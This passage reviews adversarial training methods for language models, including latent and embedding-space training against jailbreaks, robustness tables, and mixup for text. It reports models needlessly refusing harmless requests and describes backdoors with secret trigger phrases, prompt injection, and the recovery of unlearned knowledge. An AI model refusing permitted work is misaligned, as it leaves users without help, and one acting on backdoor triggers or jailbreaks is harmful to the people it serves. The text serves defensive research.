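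Unlike image models, text models can also respond to adversarial training by moving their inputs, the word embeddings, further apart. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline network, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", presumably because the two words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training, "bad" dropped to 19th, while training with random noise left it in the top ten. A network that separates these embeddings can resist small perturbations without becoming less sensitive to the difference between the words.

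The choice of radius may explain part of the contrast with images. SMART was designed to improve clean accuracy and used a radius of 0.00001 per coordinate, while image researchers usually choose a radius that an attacker might use. AdvProp raised clean accuracy on images too, using small perturbations and separate normalisation layers.

Adversarial fine-tuning of this kind is still used, but simpler penalties can work equally well. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a logical reasoning competition, scored 57.53 with both FreeLB and a less compute-intensive penalty on inconsistent predictions. It did not use FreeLB with the larger model because of the computation required.

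### Latent adversarial training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers find wordings, called jailbreaks, that bypass the refusals. Searching for jailbreaks during training is slow because the search has to try discrete changes to the text. Latent adversarial training is faster because it perturbs hidden activations instead and can use gradients to search for the perturbations.

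In the targeted version of Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. Let $f$ be the part of the model that computes the activations and $g$ the part that turns them into an answer. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

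$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Training then updates the weights to lower $\ell(g(f(x)+\delta^*),y)$, so that the model refuses despite the perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers at once and add ordinary conversations to the training data to preserve the model's abilities. They hypothesise that activations represent concepts more abstractly than tokens do, so a single perturbation could stand in for many wordings. A related method, embedding-space adversarial training, perturbs only the embeddings.

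### Robustness at the expense of ability

The embedding version can make a model far more robust but much less useful. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied it to six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows two percentages: the attack success rate, averaged here over six kinds of jailbreak, and the win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model.

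| Model | Attack success, before | After | Win rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60 | 8 | 77 | 37 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 5 | 91 | 16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 12 | 87 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 2 | 86 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 13 | 91 | 77 |
| Gemma-2B | 22 | 6 | 64 | 42 |

Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input. They study a linear transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt, and they bound its loss when an attacker alters some of those examples. The part of the bound that depends on training is proportional to

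$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions. A larger training radius $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound if the matrix stays the same. But doubling every embedding has the same effect on this ratio as halving $\varepsilon$, which is the loophole that Miyato and colleagues closed by rescaling.

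Following the theory, Fu and Wang penalised the variance of the singular values to keep them close together. With this penalty, Vicuna's win rate after training was 65% instead of 37%, though the model was slightly less robust. Llama-3.1's win rate, however, fell further, from 46% to 30%. These runs also gave the safety loss a fifth of its former weight, so the penalty may not account for all of Vicuna's improvement.

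Perturbing embeddings does not always work better than ordinary training on text. *SecPO* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. After preference training on fixed examples of attack text, 1.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.2% to 7.0% for six versions with embedding perturbations. Increasing the attack steps from five to ten in one version lowered attack success from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge and reasoning test, from 45.2% to 25.9%.

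Testing models against only one attack at a time also makes defences look stronger than they are. *MixAT* (2025) counted a harmful request as a failure if any attack in a varied set succeeded. It also measured how often models answered harmless requests that look suspicious, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. The results below are for Zephyr-7B, in percent.

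| Training | MMLU | Answers harmless requests | Some attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.2 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 54.8 | 50.8 | 70.0 |
| Latent, predictions kept close to the original model's | 55.4 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
| Latent, with ordinary fine-tuning | 22.9 | 38.4 | 52.5 |
| Reworded requests only | 56.4 | 94.0 | 77.5 |
| Reworded requests with perturbed embeddings | 55.8 | 74.0 | 15.0 |

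The last row is MixAT's own method, which rewords a request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. Combining the two steps made the model much more robust than either step alone, but the model still refused about a quarter of the harmless requests, and the Llama-3-8B version refused 60% of them. The attack rates all move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that only 40 requests were tested, so small differences mean little. One of the latent models scored below 25% on MMLU, which is the score expected from guessing. Poor settings may be the cause, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to the choice of data, layers and radius.

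### Needless refusals

Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests and that its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 61.3%. In MixAT's test, a released Llama-3 model with latent adversarial training answered only 63.6% of harmless requests. Two differences between the tests could explain the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and these may have been less misleading than MixAT's. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently.

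*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these refusals occur because training pushes the activations of harmful requests away from those of harmless ones, and harmless requests that look suspicious can end up on the harmful side. After training, the paper's method uses a linear classifier to detect such requests from their activations, then shifts the activations just far enough along the classifier's weight vector to bring them back among ordinary requests. The classifier must not mistake a disguised harmful request for a harmless one, or the correction would help the attacker.

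### Behaviour on inputs absent from training

The most direct evidence that latent training generalises comes from backdoors, hidden flaws that make a model behave harmfully whenever a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove five backdoors without using the phrases, and scored the safety of the models' answers with a reward model. Latent training greatly improved the scores for all five. For one model, the score with the secret phrase was −7.0 initially, −1.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.8 after preference training with latent perturbations. Without the phrase, the two trained versions scored about the same (4.1 and 3.9).

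The unwanted behaviour may still be present in a form that is easy to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained models to forget hazardous knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of it. This retraining closed 75% of the gap to the original model's test scores, or 60% if the forgetting had used latent perturbations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas and Petrova (2025) found that latent training concentrated Llama 2 7B's representation of refusal. The model became more resistant to attacks that subtract a refusal direction computed from another model, but more vulnerable when the direction came from its own activations.

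Sheshadri and colleagues used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computing resources needed for latent training by updating far fewer weights, but tests only language models that act as classifiers.

### Mixup for text

Like Manifold Mixup on images, mixup for text classification can average the embeddings or hidden activations of two sentences, along with their labels. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, mixup helped when labelled examples were scarce but not with the full training data.

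*The Art of Mixology* (2026) notes that text mixup is still mostly limited to classification. A model that generates text predicts each token from all the previous ones, so averaging two texts makes every later prediction depend on a blend of two unrelated contexts. The paper uses mixup to hide private text during fine-tuning, not to improve generalisation.

*SFTMix* (2024) largely avoids the problem when fine-tuning on instructions and answers. It uses a reference model to sort the training examples into confident and unconfident halves, and pairs one example from each. The model being trained processes the two texts separately. SFTMix then averages their final representations at each token position, along with the labels for the next token, and adds the loss on these averages to the ordinary loss. Only a linear layer and the conversion to probabilities follow, so this amounts to averaging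 the logits, as ProbMix does. The method therefore limits the model's confidence but does not directly constrain how the transformer behaves between two texts.

*LM-mixup* (2025) uses a language model to combine several texts into a new one. Despite its name, it does not average vectors, so it does not encourage linear behaviour. There seems to be little work on mixup for the reward models used to train chat models.

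### What a small distance means

Few studies directly measure smoothness in these models. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of fine-tuned classifiers, while the work on jailbreaks mostly reports how often attacks succeed. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on that measure, but it would be smooth only because its output was constant.

In ordinary language models, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changed within large regions but switched sharply at their borders, and the borders were sharper in larger models and after more training. Mixup instead trains networks to change their output steadily along the whole path. A path between two prompts typically crossed one border, while hundreds or thousands of the network's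 internal gates changed sign. Counting those sign changes, as Novak and colleagues did for image networks, would therefore be a poor measure of how abruptly the output changes here.

A small distance between two points in activation space thus implies similar outputs only if no border lies between them. Nearby points can also differ in meaning, as with "good" and "bad", and two wordings of the same request can be far apart. In MixAT's tests, the Zephyr model trained on perturbed embeddings complied with 2.5% of harmful requests in their original wording but 40% when they were reworded persuasively.

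Distances also depend on the scale of the vectors, so the same radius can be negligible in one model and large in another. Fu and Wang used a radius of 0.05 for all six models, which may partly explain why the same training lowered Mistral's win rate by 75 points and Qwen's by only 14.
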